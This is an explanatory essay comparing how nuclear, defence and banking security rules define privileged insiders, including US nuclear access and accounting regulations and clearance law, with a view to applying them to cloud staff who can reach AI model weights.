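# Who counts as a privileged insider: definitions in nuclear, defence and banking rules, and their use for cloud staff and AI model weights

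## What an insider is, and what a definition has to settle

An insider is a person whose authorised access, authority or knowledge would help them harm what an organisation protects. Nearly everyone who works for an organisation fits that description to some extent, so security rules usually single out a smaller group, privileged insiders, whose position would let them do serious harm and who therefore face stricter vetting or control than other staff. Rules for nuclear sites, classified defence work and banks all single out such a group, but they cover different people, partly because they protect different things and partly because they use different criteria.

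A database administrator who manages a bank's customer records might work for an outsourcing firm, in that firm's office, and never have entered the bank. Her account lets her read, change or delete any record. Whether she is a privileged insider of the bank depends on the kind of rule the bank applies.

A role test counts people by the job or office they hold. She is not on a list of the bank's directors and senior managers, but she is probably on one that includes database administration, provided it was meant to cover jobs outside the bank. An access test counts people by the places, materials, information or systems they can reach, and she meets it. A contract test counts people by their legal tie to the organisation, such as employee, contractor or supplier's employee. A rule for the bank's own employees excludes her. Extending it to suppliers' employees would cover her, but it would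 also cover the outsourcing firm's receptionist, who cannot reach any records.

### The nuclear definition

Actual definitions tend to mix these tests. One of the more carefully worded comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that helps states secure nuclear material. Its non-binding guidance from January 2020, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, defines an insider as an individual with authorised access to nuclear material, to the facilities and activities around it, or to sensitive information, who could commit or facilitate a criminal or intentional unauthorised act against them. Because the test is whether someone "could" do this, a loyal engineer with thirty years' service is an insider, and calling her one is not an accusation. The IAEA uses a separate term, "insider adversary", for someone who knowingly does harm.

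According to the IAEA, an insider has at least one of three advantages over an outside attacker: access, authority or knowledge. Access covers the areas, equipment and information that the person's work requires, including remote computer access. Authority is the power to carry out operations and perhaps to direct other employees. Knowledge ranges from slight to expert, and it matters most where it would let someone bypass the physical protection, the accounting for nuclear material or the response plans.

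One advantage, such as authority, can be enough. The IAEA gives the example of a headquarters manager who has little physical access to a plant but has the authority to issue a counterfeit order for delivery to an outside location. A count of people with badges for the storage vault would miss this manager.

The definition requires authorised access, but the example suggests that authority alone might be enough. The IAEA mostly avoids this problem by using "access" very broadly, to cover locations and material, internal or remote use of computers and networks, and sensitive information about the facility. The manager almost certainly has some of that access, but so do many harmless office workers at the same company. The manager differs from them in having the authority to send material somewhere. An access test limited to doors and passwords would therefore need a role test beside it to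 cover this case.

The IAEA gives little weight to whether a person has a contract with the operator. An insider can hold any position, from the highest to the lowest, and people the operator does not employ can also be potential insider threats if they have authorised access from time to time. Examples include vendors, contractors, first responders and inspectors from the regulator. Inspectors are the clearest example, because they have no commercial tie to the operator and may see more of the plant than most of its staff.

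Motive does not determine who counts as an insider either, though it matters for what happens afterwards. A malicious insider means to do harm. A coerced insider acts under pressure such as blackmail. An unwitting insider means no harm and does not know that an attacker is exploiting them, as when someone clicks a link in an email that seems to come from a trusted sender. A background check might find the debts that make a person easy to blackmail, but it will do very little about the person who clicks the link, and if that person runs the plant's network, the damage could be just as bad. This is a good reason to count people by what their position allows them to do and leave judging their character to the vetting.

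### Wider definitions

Outside the nuclear field, a common reference point is CERT, the cybersecurity division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has studied insiders since 2001 and has collected more than 3,000 cases. The seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman et al., 2021) defines an insider as someone who "has or had authorized access to an organization's critical assets". A critical asset is anything whose loss or damage would severely affect the organisation's essential work, and it can be a person, information, technology or a building.

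The words "or had" cover former staff, whom the IAEA's definition does not mention. CERT's own cases give some support for including them. Termination is the most frequent stressor in the collection, with 375 incidents, followed by resignation with 245. But these counts may include people who did the damage while still employed, which weakens the evidence.

Gardner and colleagues leave a person's legal tie to the organisation out of their definition of an insider. They use it only to describe people as employees, contractors, consultants or a "trusted external entity", meaning an outsider to whom the organisation has given authorised access. *Understanding Insider Risk*, a set of CERT slides (Osterritter, 2022), restores the legal tie to the definition. An insider must be an "employee, contractor, or other business partner" and must also have, or have had, authorised access to critical assets.

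The two versions will usually pick out the same people, but one of Osterritter's cases shows how they might differ. A technology company hired a document-imaging firm to copy trade secrets in preparation for a lawsuit. The firm had too much work, and a relative informally took on someone to help. The helper stole and posted trade secrets, design notes and correspondence, and the company lost about $25 million. Osterritter describes the helper as a contractor who was working unofficially. A contract test that relied on paperwork would have missed the helper, because there was none. An access test does better, since the helper had the documents, but calling that access "authorised" is a stretch. The company had authorised the imaging firm, and nothing in the case suggests that it knew the helper existed. A definition can't put someone on a list if nobody at the organisation has heard of them,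 but it can make the supplier responsible for reporting who handles the material.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses an even wider definition. In its *Defining Insider Threats*, an insider is any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. The examples include people who know its pricing, costs, strengths and weaknesses. The IAEA treats knowledge as an advantage that people with authorised access may have, whereas under CISA's definition knowledge alone is enough, so a retired salesman who remembers the price list is an insider. That breadth does no harm in a training course meant to make staff think about carelessness and accidents as well as theft, but it covers too many people to be used for deciding whom to vet.

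All of these definitions are about people. CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* in September 2026, and the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). The new material does not treat AI agents, programs that act on their own inside a company's systems, as insiders. Rex Booth, the security chief of the software company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that the category now includes them. An agent can meet an access test, but it has no employment contract and a criminal records check on it would be meaningless. For vetting purposes, the list therefore still has to name the people who control the agent and set its permissions.

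### Insiders by degree

Bishop and Gates, in *Defining the Insider Threat*, argue against definitions like the ones so far, which treat a person as either an insider or not. They say researchers use the word inconsistently, and cite a report from the think tank RAND that requires an insider to be already trusted in one place but not in another. They also doubt that organisations still have a clear boundary between inside and outside, given mobile computing, outsourcing and contracting.

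They instead call someone an insider with respect to a particular resource, and to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose Alice and Bob both have privileges in an organisation. Bob is more of an insider for the resources over which he has more privileges than Alice, while Alice may be more of one for others. If the worry is that printed documents might leave the building, the janitor is an insider, and Alice and Bob, who both work remotely, are not.

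To turn this into a method, Bishop and Gates group everything a person can reach or do, including physical access, into a "protection domain". The organisation then values each domain by the damage that misuse could cause. If the value is a single number, everybody can be placed in one ranking. The value can also be a vector, a list of separate scores, which may leave some pairs of people with no order between them.

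A small invented example shows the difference. Score each person on customer records and on source code:

- database administrator: (9, 0)
- developer: (0, 7)
- systems administrator: (9, 7)

The systems administrator ranks above each of the other two, with one score higher and the other at least as high. The database administrator and the developer cannot be ranked against each other this way, because each is ahead on one score. For such pairs, Bishop and Gates propose measuring how far each is from their least upper bound, the lowest point that is at least as high as both of them on both scores. Here that point is (9, 7). The database administrator is 7 away and the developer 9, so the database administrator is presumably the greater risk. Bishop and Gates leave the choice of distance measure open, and a different measure or different scoring could reverse the answer.

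People with similar protection domains then form a group, whatever their jobs. This deliberately departs from the role test. Bishop and Gates point out that people often have more or less access than their role normally gives, and that the attribute that matters may have nothing to do with the job, such as being in the building after five in the afternoon.

The proposal describes the facts better than a yes-or-no definition does, but its values are difficult to set. Bishop and Gates want senior executives and security administrators to set them jointly, yet Gardner and colleagues warn that people often claim the asset they know and control is the most critical one in the organisation. Bishop, Engle and colleagues rank resources by business value and obtain an ordered list of the users who could do the greatest damage, so a security team knows where to look first. A regulator who wants to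 require vetting still has to choose a cutoff on that list, but can apply stricter requirements to some insiders than to others. The IAEA, for instance, recommends more frequent and more thorough checks for people who administer networks, facilitate remote access to sensitive information or work with nuclear material than for people in human resources.

### From the asset to the list

Whichever definition a regime starts from, it has to name the asset and the harmful act, choose a test, list the people who meet it, attach consequences, and remove people when the reason for listing them ends. In the AI case, the asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. A developer may keep them on the machines of a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power and storage from its data centres. Another company's staff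 may run even a "private" cloud, one that serves a single organisation.

A definition has to say which assets it covers, and the answer is not always obvious. The IAEA includes equipment that nobody would want to steal but that protects things they would, such as surveillance systems and exit monitors. It also warns that a thief could build up a dangerous quantity of nuclear material by taking small amounts of a less closely guarded kind, so staff who handle only that kind may also count as insiders. For model weights, a definition has to say which copies count. It should treat a backup the same as the copy in daily use, since either one can be run.

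Who counts as an insider depends on the harmful act as well as the asset. Copying model weights requires the ability to read them, and tampering with them requires the ability to write to them. A technician who can do neither might still be able to cut off the machines that run the model. A rule against theft and a rule against sabotage would therefore cover overlapping but different sets of people at the same cloud provider.

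Once an organisation has chosen a test, it can list its insiders. Gardner and colleagues recommend that it establish, for each critical asset, who has authorised access, what kind of access each person has, and how access is granted and revoked. It should then work out how each current or former user could do damage with their permissions and knowledge. People who could grant themselves access they do not now hold are easy to miss.

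The consequences may be vetting, monitoring, an escort, or a two-person rule, under which an act or an entry needs two authorised people, each able to notice misuse by the other. These consequences also affect how many people are counted. If everyone who enters a vital area must pass a trustworthiness assessment, a plant has a reason to let fewer people in, and the IAEA wants the number kept to the minimum necessary. It also allows temporary repair staff, construction workers and visitors to enter without an assessment if an authorised person escorts them. A repairer with an escort therefore stays off the list of people with unescorted access, but would have to be on it to do the same work alone.

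A contract test is most likely to mislead about when to remove access, because the reason for access can end well before the contract does. Another of Osterritter's cases concerns a computer engineer who went on medical leave, downloaded proprietary documents from abroad, and took a job with a foreign firm. The engineer then returned to work, downloaded more than 200 technical documents outside the scope of the job, carried out two large bags of material, and resigned the next day. After resigning, the engineer came back to the site and downloaded more. A random search at an airport found $600 million worth of trade secrets in the engineer's luggage. For most of this time the engineer was an employee in good standing. The IAEA advises cancelling access when the position, employment or contract ends, and changing the passwords, encryption keys and access codes that the person knew. To protect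 what the person remembers, it can suggest only a non-disclosure agreement.

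## Nuclear sites: who can reach material, vital equipment and the accounts

In the United States, a company licensed to run a nuclear power plant must put certain people through an access authorisation programme. The company investigates their backgrounds, has a psychologist assess them and decides whether they are trustworthy enough to have access. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56) sets out who these people are. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, wrote the rule and inspects plants for compliance.

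### Four groups at a power plant

Most people in the programme are probably there because they have unescorted access to the plant's protected or vital areas. The protected area is the part of the site behind the security barriers, and the vital areas inside it hold equipment whose failure could expose the public to radiation. The rule also covers people whom the company has certified as fit for unescorted access but has not yet let in. Because the test is access, the programme includes a cleaner with a badge but not a finance director without one.

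The rule also covers people whose duties let them harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness by electronic means, "either on site or remotely". An engineer who can change a plant system from an office two hundred miles away therefore counts, as the cleaner does. But the wording refers to what a person's duties permit, which can differ from what the person is able to do. If the engineer moves to another department and nobody cancels her account, she could do as much damage as before, although her duties no longer permit it. An inspector probably wouldn't accept that as a reason to leave her out, but a company that compiled its list from job descriptions would miss her.

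A role test covers the people who carry out the plant's protective strategy, such as armed officers, alarm station operators and the leaders of tactical response teams. Most of them need unescorted access anyway, so the test probably adds few people. It would add someone who helps direct the response from outside the fence.

The remaining group is the officials who decide on everyone else's access. A reviewing official does not need to go near the reactor, but a corrupt one could give an attacker a valid badge. People who handle the files behind those decisions raise the same concern, so psychologists who assess applicants and whoever manages the database of personal records must either join the programme or pass a similar evaluation. Background screeners outside the company's direct control get a lighter evaluation, which covers identity, local criminal records, credit, three years of employment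 and character.

None of the four groups is defined by who employs the person, although only the licence holder may grant unescorted access. Escorted visitors are normally outside the programme. The exception is anyone whom another plant has refused access. Regardless of what they could reach today, they must complete the whole initial process before they can enter, even with an escort, or operate plant systems, even under supervision.

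### The inner group and the monthly list

Within the programme, 10 CFR 73.56 singles out a smaller group for closer attention. Everyone with unescorted access has a new criminal record and credit check at least every five years. People in the inner group have these checks at least every three years, and a new psychological assessment every five. They also have a clinical interview when they first apply, whereas other applicants have one only if their test results raise a concern. The inner group consists of:

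- people with extensive knowledge of the plant's defences, such as security instructors and the security managers on site and at head office
- people who can grant unescorted access
- people who search for weapons, explosives and other contraband
- people with access to, extensive knowledge of, or administrative control over the plant's protected computer systems, such as network administrators and IT security staff
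- armed officers, alarm station operators, armourers and reactor operators, together with the staff who run plant systems outside the control room

Seniority has little to do with who belongs to the inner group. Someone who searches bags at the gate may know almost nothing about the reactor and have no authority over anyone, but could let explosives in by looking away. For computer systems, access, knowledge or control is enough on its own, so a specialist who designed the network but has no administrator password still belongs to the group, provided she is in the programme.

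A separate list names the people who may enter each vital area alone. It may include only people who still need to enter that area for their work, and the manager who directs their work must approve it and reapprove it at least every 31 days. This deals fairly well with the problem of people keeping access they no longer need. A pump specialist who finishes a job in one vital area should come off that area's list within about a month, even if her contract, background check and badge for the rest of the site are still valid.

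The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in June to relax both arrangements. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would keep the four groups but give the inner group criminal record checks every five years, the same as everyone else. Repeat credit checks would end for everybody because the NRC has found that they add little. If a company joined a federal monitoring programme, such as an FBI service that automatically reports new criminal activity, record checks would take place every ten years for everyone, and managers could re-approve the vital-area list every six months. The inner group would then differ from the others in little more than the initial interview and the repeat psychological assessment.

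The ten-year interval makes some sense, since an automatic FBI report of an arrest is better than finding out at the next check. But those reports don't justify reviewing the access list every six months instead of monthly. The monthly review checks whether a technician still needs to enter the pump room, which the FBI doesn't know.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects to much more than the list. It argues that the plan as a whole would let owners dramatically weaken their protection against terrorists. The NRC took public comments on the proposal until 27 July 2026.

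The monthly list can miss people who are able to do serious damage without endangering the public through radiation. In August 2014 someone at Doel-4, a Belgian reactor, opened a valve and drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine. The turbine overheated and was badly damaged, and the reactor stayed off for more than four months. No radiation escaped. The operator concluded that the act was deliberate, but years later investigators had still not named a culprit. Under the US rule, anyone with unescorted access to the protected area would have been in the programme, so the company would at least have vetted a saboteur who worked there. But the definition of a vital area depends on danger to the public from radiation. A turbine hall need not meet it, so a person with access to the hall might not be on the monthly list.

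### Lighter rules for some new plants

The same four groups appear, with small changes, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* (10 CFR 73.120). This rule applies to plants that the NRC licenses under Part 53, a framework for advanced reactors issued in March 2026, but only if they meet a further security criterion. Other Part 53 plants follow 73.56, as older plants do. The NRC is less strict with the qualifying plants because it considers human actions there a lower security risk.

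The changes to the groups are minor. Unescorted access now includes controlled access areas where the plant uses or stores licensed material, and the people who carry out the protective strategy no longer include police officers. The requirements for people in these groups change more. There is no longer a psychological assessment, an inner group or a 31-day list. Instead, the company keeps a list of everyone it has approved, reviews each person's access once a year and repeats the criminal record check within ten years.

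A network administrator at one of these plants therefore faces the same minimum checks as a storekeeper. That is defensible if the plant's design means an administrator can do very little damage. But if the safety case is wrong, the mistake affects how everyone at the plant is treated, including the people best placed to exploit it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to extend this lighter programme to plants licensed under its older frameworks. Their owners would have to show that attackers have no achievable "target set", roughly a combination of equipment they could disable to cause a dangerous release. In showing this, owners could not rely on operators or guards to intervene.

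The proposal would also let new plants bring workers into the programme later. Under 73.56, a new plant must have its programme running before fuel arrives. The NRC would move this deadline to just before staff first load the fuel into the reactor. It allowed this at two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in 2021, and argues that unused fuel is no riskier in storage on the site than it was in transit. Until the programme starts, workers near the fuel would face only the screening and access controls that the site uses during construction.

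### Sorting jobs by what the holder could do

Unlike ordinary power reactor fuel, the material at a few licensed sites, such as highly enriched uranium or plutonium, is usable in a weapon as it stands. At these sites, theft matters as much as sabotage. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements* for access to this material, 10 CFR 11.11, apply to certain sites with at least a "formula quantity", which is 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 2 kilograms of plutonium. Each company must identify every job in which a person could steal material or commit sabotage that would expose the public to radiation.

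The person might do this alone, by directing or coercing someone else, or with an accomplice who lacks NRC-U, the higher of the NRC's two authorisations for such sites. Anyone in a job that meets the test needs NRC-U. The lower authorisation, NRC-R, is enough for other jobs that involve unescorted access to the protected area.

The rule's examples of jobs that need NRC-U include every position in the security force and any job with unescorted access to the material, vital areas or alarm stations. They also include managers who can direct the guards, change security procedures or direct the routine movement of material. The IAEA's headquarters manager with the counterfeit delivery order would therefore be on the list. The test is role-based in form, since the company ends up with a list of jobs, but each job is listed because of what its holder could do.

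The condition about the accomplice leaves out thefts that depend on the help of someone who already holds NRC-U. Without it, every job on the site would need NRC-U, the higher category, because almost anyone could help a vault worker steal something, for example by lending a car.

The drawback is that the rule relies on NRC-U holders being honest. A stock clerk who can't enter the vault but can alter its records might hide a theft for years with a vault worker's help. The vault worker must already hold NRC-U, so this risk does not put the clerk's job in the higher category. Her job qualifies only if she could manage the theft alone, by directing or coercing someone, or with an accomplice who lacks NRC-U, such as a warehouse hand. The rule's examples are not exhaustive, and a careful company could still argue for including her job, but the wording does not clearly require it.

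### Keeping the accounts

The harm the clerk could do depends on how the site tracks its material. The IAEA's 2015 guide *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* describes a system that includes custody, measurement, records and a physical inventory.

Custody means responsibility for holding the material and for knowing where every quantity of it is. The operator divides the site into "material balance areas", each perhaps a laboratory, a few rooms or a building. Each area should be small enough for staff to tell where a loss occurred. Every container or batch belongs to exactly one area, and preferably one person is responsible for everything in that area. When a container moves to another area, custody passes to another person.

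Staff then weigh the material, take samples, work out its composition and note the uncertainty of each measurement. For every receipt, movement and shipment, they record what the item is, where it came from and went, how much material it contains, and who signed for it. The running total from these records is called the book inventory.

At intervals, staff check what is actually there and compare it with the books:

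inventory difference = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The IAEA calls the result "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, even when nobody has stolen anything, because measurements are imperfect and some material stays in pipes and equipment. The accountants have to judge whether the difference is too large for these causes to explain.

A physical inventory can reliably detect theft only if the people who hold the material do not control its records. A custodian who also kept the books could take some material and reduce the recorded quantity to match the physical count. The IAEA therefore suggests dividing the work so that, for example, one person calibrates a scale and weighs a container, and another independently records the result. The accounting manager should be independent of the departments that handle, process or store the material. Guards should not see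 the accounts without the accounting department's permission, and accountants should not have access to the alarms without the security department's permission.

Computers make the accounts quicker to check, but they add another potential insider, the person who runs the system. The IAEA wants each user to see only the data their job requires and to make entries only for their assigned areas. It also wants at least two people to verify both the handling of an item and the record of it. These controls don't restrain the person running the system, and the guide specifically calls for measures against malicious acts by the system's administrator or manager. One measure is to keep enough duplicate records to reconstruct the accounts if someone alters or destroys them.

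In the United States, 10 CFR 74.43, which FindLaw reproduces, requires part of this at sites with a middle category of material, less sensitive than the formula quantities in 11.11. Accounting must be independent of production, and different people must hold the key responsibilities. One person must have overall charge of the accounts and be senior enough to make objective decisions. That person might never handle the material but could help someone hide a theft.

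The accounts may come to matter more at these sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes new security aims for the middle category, but those on detecting the removal of material refer only to an "external adversary". Catching an insider would then depend largely on background checks, surveillance and the accounts.

### Thefts too small to show

A thief can take nuclear material all at once or a little at a time. Taking it gradually, which the IAEA calls protracted theft, is harder to detect because each loss may be too small to distinguish from ordinary measurement error.

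The US accounting rule, as FindLaw gives it, requires a site to take an inventory at least every nine months. The standard error of the inventory difference should not exceed 0.125 percent of the active inventory. The standard error measures how far the difference is likely to vary through measurement error alone, and the active inventory is roughly the material that entered into the calculation for the period. For highly enriched uranium, the site must investigate and report any difference that exceeds both three standard errors and 300 grams of uranium-235.

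Suppose a plant works in small batches that add up to an active inventory of 80 kilograms of uranium-235 over nine months. The standard error can be as high as 100 grams. At that level, the plant has to report a difference above three standard errors, or 300 grams.

Suppose a worker can get past the radiation monitors and takes 4 grams a week. After 39 weeks she has 156 grams. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the difference between the books and the physical count exceeds 300 grams is about 7 percent. The accountants then adjust the books to match the count, as the rule requires, so the missing 156 grams disappears from the current stock figures and the next period starts from the adjusted total. After four inventories, or three years, she has 624 grams and roughly a three in four chance of never having triggered a report.

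The plant is more likely to detect the thefts if it adds up the differences from successive inventories. The total she has stolen grows in proportion to the number of inventories, while the random error grows only with its square root. After four inventories the total difference should be about 624 grams, just over three times the standard error of 100 × √4 = 200 grams. This assumes that the errors in one inventory are independent of those in the next, which would not be true if a scale always read slightly wrong. Even so, the plant has good reason to keep the old differences, and the IAEA includes the cumulative difference among the figures that processing plants should evaluate.

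The clerk can defeat this check too. The worker now takes 16 grams a week, and the clerk records 12 of them as waste. The inventory difference is still 156 grams, so neither the single inventory nor the running total looks worse than before. But the worker gets 624 grams in nine months, as much as she could have taken in three years on her own. The clerk has never touched any uranium and may have no badge for the building where it is. An access test would count the clerk only if it covered the accounts as well as places.

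Even permission to read the accounts could help a thief. Someone who can see how close recent differences have come to 300 grams can tell the worker how much to take next time. A rule that counted only people who can edit the records would miss this person. Reading is much less useful than editing, though, so it would make sense to treat the two differently.

Matthew Bunn wrote in a 2015 commentary on the IAEA guide, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, that Soviet facilities used to treat any gap between the books and the stock as waste, and that more than one US facility has done the same. The guide tells operators to measure the waste rather than assume it accounts for the gap. It also recommends that someone other than the clerk record the result.

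Good accounts are also of little use if nobody believes them. Bunn's example is a leak, rather than a theft, at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) in the United Kingdom in 2005. The plant's modern accounting system showed that plutonium was missing, but the operators told the accounting staff that the system must be at fault. The gap grew with each accounting period, and many months passed before anyone found the missing material in a basement cell, in a large pool of acid containing 160 kilograms of plutonium, or eighty formula quantities by the US definition.

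In Bunn's account, the operators at THORP were honest but wrong. A dishonest operator with the same influence could have explained away a theft the same way. Separating operators from accountants does not help much if the accountant gives way whenever the operator objects, and a list of people with access to the accounts would not show who has that kind of influence. Bunn supports the IAEA's recommendation to investigate discrepancies immediately, which at least makes it harder for one department to talk another out of looking.

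### Two people in the room

Checking the accounts might confirm a theft only days or weeks after it happened. To catch one in progress, a site needs cameras, alarms or people watching. The two-person rule is a common way to have people watching. The IAEA guide recommends that the two have an unobstructed view of each other or of the material, and that each be able to recognise unauthorised activity or incorrect procedures.

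Bunn, writing for the Belfer Center, doubts that practice matches this. Russian regulations, as he described them in 2015, required two people to enter a material area together but not necessarily to stay together. Even in the United States, he says, it would be hard to argue that everyone in a two-person team can spot a theft. He compares the problem to a magic show, where people miss the trick even while watching the performer's hands. He concludes that the rule alone does not have a very high chance of detecting a theft, though it probably deters some people from trying.

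The two-person rule also affects who counts as an insider. If every entry needs two authorised people, the site may have to authorise more people than the work requires. The second person has to understand the job well enough to notice wrongdoing, so they will often know enough to do the same thing themselves. A site therefore can't sensibly give them a lighter check on the grounds that they are only a witness. The rule offers little protection if the two people collude.

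### Changing the job instead of vetting the person

The US Energy Department, whose responsibilities include nuclear weapons, has a stricter programme for its own sites. The *Human Reliability Program* (Title 10, Part 712 of the Code of Federal Regulations) requires people in certain positions to hold a high-level security authorisation and be recertified every year. They undergo medical, supervisory and security reviews and random drug and alcohol tests. The programme applies equally to employees of the department and of its contractors.

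Section 712.10 covers positions with access to Category I nuclear material, the most sensitive category, or responsibility for protecting or transporting it. It also covers positions that involve nuclear explosive duties, or working with, protecting or transporting nuclear explosives or selected components. A position can also qualify solely because it gives access to information about weaknesses in the systems that protect these items in transit. A local manager can nominate any other position that could significantly affect national security or cause unacceptable damage, but a senior official has to approve it.

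The definition of access includes a situation that may put someone close to Category I material or give them control over it. It also includes being close enough to material or an explosive to have an opportunity to steal, damage or tamper with it despite the controls. A technician who works beside a locked container might therefore have access without a key, if the lock would not stop her. This definition is tied more closely to what a person could do than the power plant rule, which refers to what their duties permit.

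Before nominating a position for the programme, the manager must analyse the risks it poses. If tighter physical, administrative or other controls would keep the position out of the programme, the site must introduce them where practicable. For example, if a maintenance worker services a ventilation unit inside a storage vault and the site can move the unit's controls into the corridor, she may no longer need to enter the vault. The site would then have one fewer privileged insider and would have removed her opportunity for theft, which vetting could not do.

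This duty applies only to positions that a manager nominates. Positions that plainly involve Category I material or nuclear explosives need certification without a nomination, so the provision does not clearly require a site to redesign them, though doing so would often be wise. The provision's main effect is probably to stop managers from using the catch-all as an easy substitute for a better lock or procedure.

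The programme may need periodic renewal to survive. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) was due to give a set of regulations, including Part 712, conditional expiry dates from 13 July, unless significant adverse comments led the department to withdraw it. The department could extend each date any number of times, by up to five years at a time, but a regulation it did not extend would lapse.

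## Defence clearances: sensitive posts, eligibility and need to know

A US government security clearance involves four separate decisions, although people tend to speak of it as one thing that somebody either has or lacks. First, an agency rates how much damage the holder of a post could do. Officials then investigate the person chosen for the post and decide whether she is eligible, meaning that the government may trust her with classified information or a sensitive post. Next, the agency gives her access to the classified information or networks she will work with. After that, she should open only what her duties require, which is known as need to know.

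These decisions don't always have the same result. A person can be eligible for access without having any, or have access to documents she doesn't need. She can also hold a sensitive post that involves no classified information. To see how each decision works, suppose a Defense Department agency wants to hire a technician to maintain a computer network that carries information classified as Secret, the level between Confidential and Top Secret.

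### Rating the post

The agency rates the technician's post before it knows who will fill it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of National Security Positions* (2015), a post counts as a national security position if its holder could, "by virtue of the nature of the position", have a material adverse effect on national security. The agency then chooses one of three levels:

- noncritical-sensitive, for posts that could cause significant or serious damage, including any that need eligibility for Confidential or Secret information
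- critical-sensitive, for posts that could cause exceptionally grave damage, including any that need eligibility for Top Secret information
- special-sensitive, for posts that could cause "inestimable" damage, including any that need eligibility for sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence with extra restrictions

The technician's post is therefore at least noncritical-sensitive. This is a role test, because the rating applies to the job, whoever holds it. But the post is rated this way mainly because it involves classified information, so the role test includes an access test.

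Many of the other grounds for a rating do not involve classified information. A post can be critical-sensitive because its holder controls more than $50 million, has unrestricted control over a supply of weapons, or could tamper undetected with critical infrastructure, if the possible damage is grave enough. A post can also qualify if its holder has unlimited access to and control over unclassified information whose disclosure would cause exceptionally grave damage, or if its holder decides who is eligible for a clearance. The last ground is much like the nuclear rule for officials who approve other people's badges.

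Several of these grounds apply only if the post holder could do the damage "independently". An official who can't release nuclear material without a colleague's agreement might fall outside them, so a two-person rule could lower the rating of a post. The list isn't exhaustive, though, and an agency that thinks the two officials might collude can still rate the post as critical-sensitive.

Whether the regulation covers a post also depends on the holder's contract. It applies to most career posts in the civil service, and agencies may extend it to contractors' posts where the law allows. A contractor's employee who does the same work as the technician might therefore hold a post that nobody has rated under this regulation, although she would still need to be eligible before seeing Secret information.

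### Sensitive posts without secrets

In 2009 the Defense Department found two employees ineligible for the posts they held. Rhonda Conyers was an accounting technician at the department's finance agency. Devon Northover was a management specialist at a commissary, a grocery store for military families. Neither job required access to classified information, but the department had rated both noncritical-sensitive. It suspended Conyers indefinitely and demoted Northover to part-time store associate.

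Employees facing such action can normally appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that requires the agency to justify its decision by a preponderance of the evidence. The department argued that the Board could not review the merits of these decisions, citing *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 case about a labourer at a naval facility who lost his job because the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court had ruled that the Board could check only whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one, whether it had followed the required procedure, and whether it could have moved him to a nonsensitive post. The Board read *Egan* as covering only access to classified information, and decided that it could hear both appeals in full.

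In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed with the Board by seven votes to three. It held that the Board may not review the merits of a Defense Department decision that someone is ineligible for a sensitive post, whether or not the post involves classified information. The court limited its ruling to the Defense Department and dismissed Conyers's part of the case as moot.

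The majority gave two main reasons. First, *Egan* rests on the government's need to judge risks to national security, and classified information is only one source of such risks. Second, the Board's standard of proof would undermine the standard for eligibility. An employee is eligible only if trusting them is "clearly consistent" with national security, so the department is supposed to refuse in doubtful cases. If it had to prove its case to the Board, the employee would tend to win those cases.

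The court also had to explain how a grocery store could matter to national security. It said that stocks of shatterproof sunglasses or rehydration backpacks might reveal that a particular unit was about to deploy, and roughly where. This is plausible, but the same reasoning applies to a store associate, who can also see the sunglasses, and the department had demoted Northover to that job. The court's better argument was that his old job involved computerised ordering and a wide range of stock reports, which would reveal more than a walk down the aisle. But this depends on which reports he could see, and his job title is only a rough guide to that.

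Judge Timothy Dyk's dissent was mainly about who had the authority to decide. He wrote that presidents had issued orders making agencies' decisions on access to classified information final, but that no order did the same for sensitive posts. Congress had exempted the CIA, the National Security Agency and the FBI from the usual appeals, and later the Defense Department's intelligence components. In 2003 it let the department set up its own appeals system, but it withdrew that power in 2008. Dyk thought none of this would have been necessary if the department had always had an inherent power to avoid the Board. He also doubted that the Board lacked the expertise to review such cases, because the department had acted against Northover over delinquent finances and the Board had judged cases about employees' debts before.

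The ruling affected many more people than the two who had appealed. Government lawyers conceded that the Defense Department alone had at least 200,000 civilians in noncritical-sensitive posts that needed no clearance. Dyk listed pending appeals by secretaries, pay technicians, a courier and a medical records technician, and wondered which jobs would not be sensitive if a grocery clerk's was. He also feared that employees would no longer be able to argue that an agency had discriminated against them or punished them for whistleblowing. The majority replied that nobody in the case had raised a whistleblowing claim. Two weeks later Senator Charles Grassley wrote to President Obama that he was "extremely concerned" about the effect on whistleblowers (Grassley, 2013).

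The department eventually rehired Conyers, according to the ACLU of DC's case page, *Northover v. Archuleta*. In March 2014, the Supreme Court declined Northover's request to hear his case. The 2015 regulation explicitly states that posts without classified access can be noncritical-sensitive or critical-sensitive.

The majority was right that people can harm national security without seeing a classified document. The regulation's list, which includes weapons and $50 million budgets, makes that fairly obvious. Dyk's worry about numbers still seems justified, because a role test without an outside check will tend to cover more and more posts. An agency may be blamed for a disaster if it rates a post too low, but rating it too high does the agency little harm. Most of the harm falls on the person in the post, who may lose her job over an unpaid debt and have no independent body to hear her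 side.

### Three tiers of investigation

Once the agency has rated the technician's post and chosen someone for it, investigators look into her background, and an official called an adjudicator decides whether she is eligible. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes this process in its audit *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). More than 100 departments and agencies take part, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out about 95 percent of the investigations.

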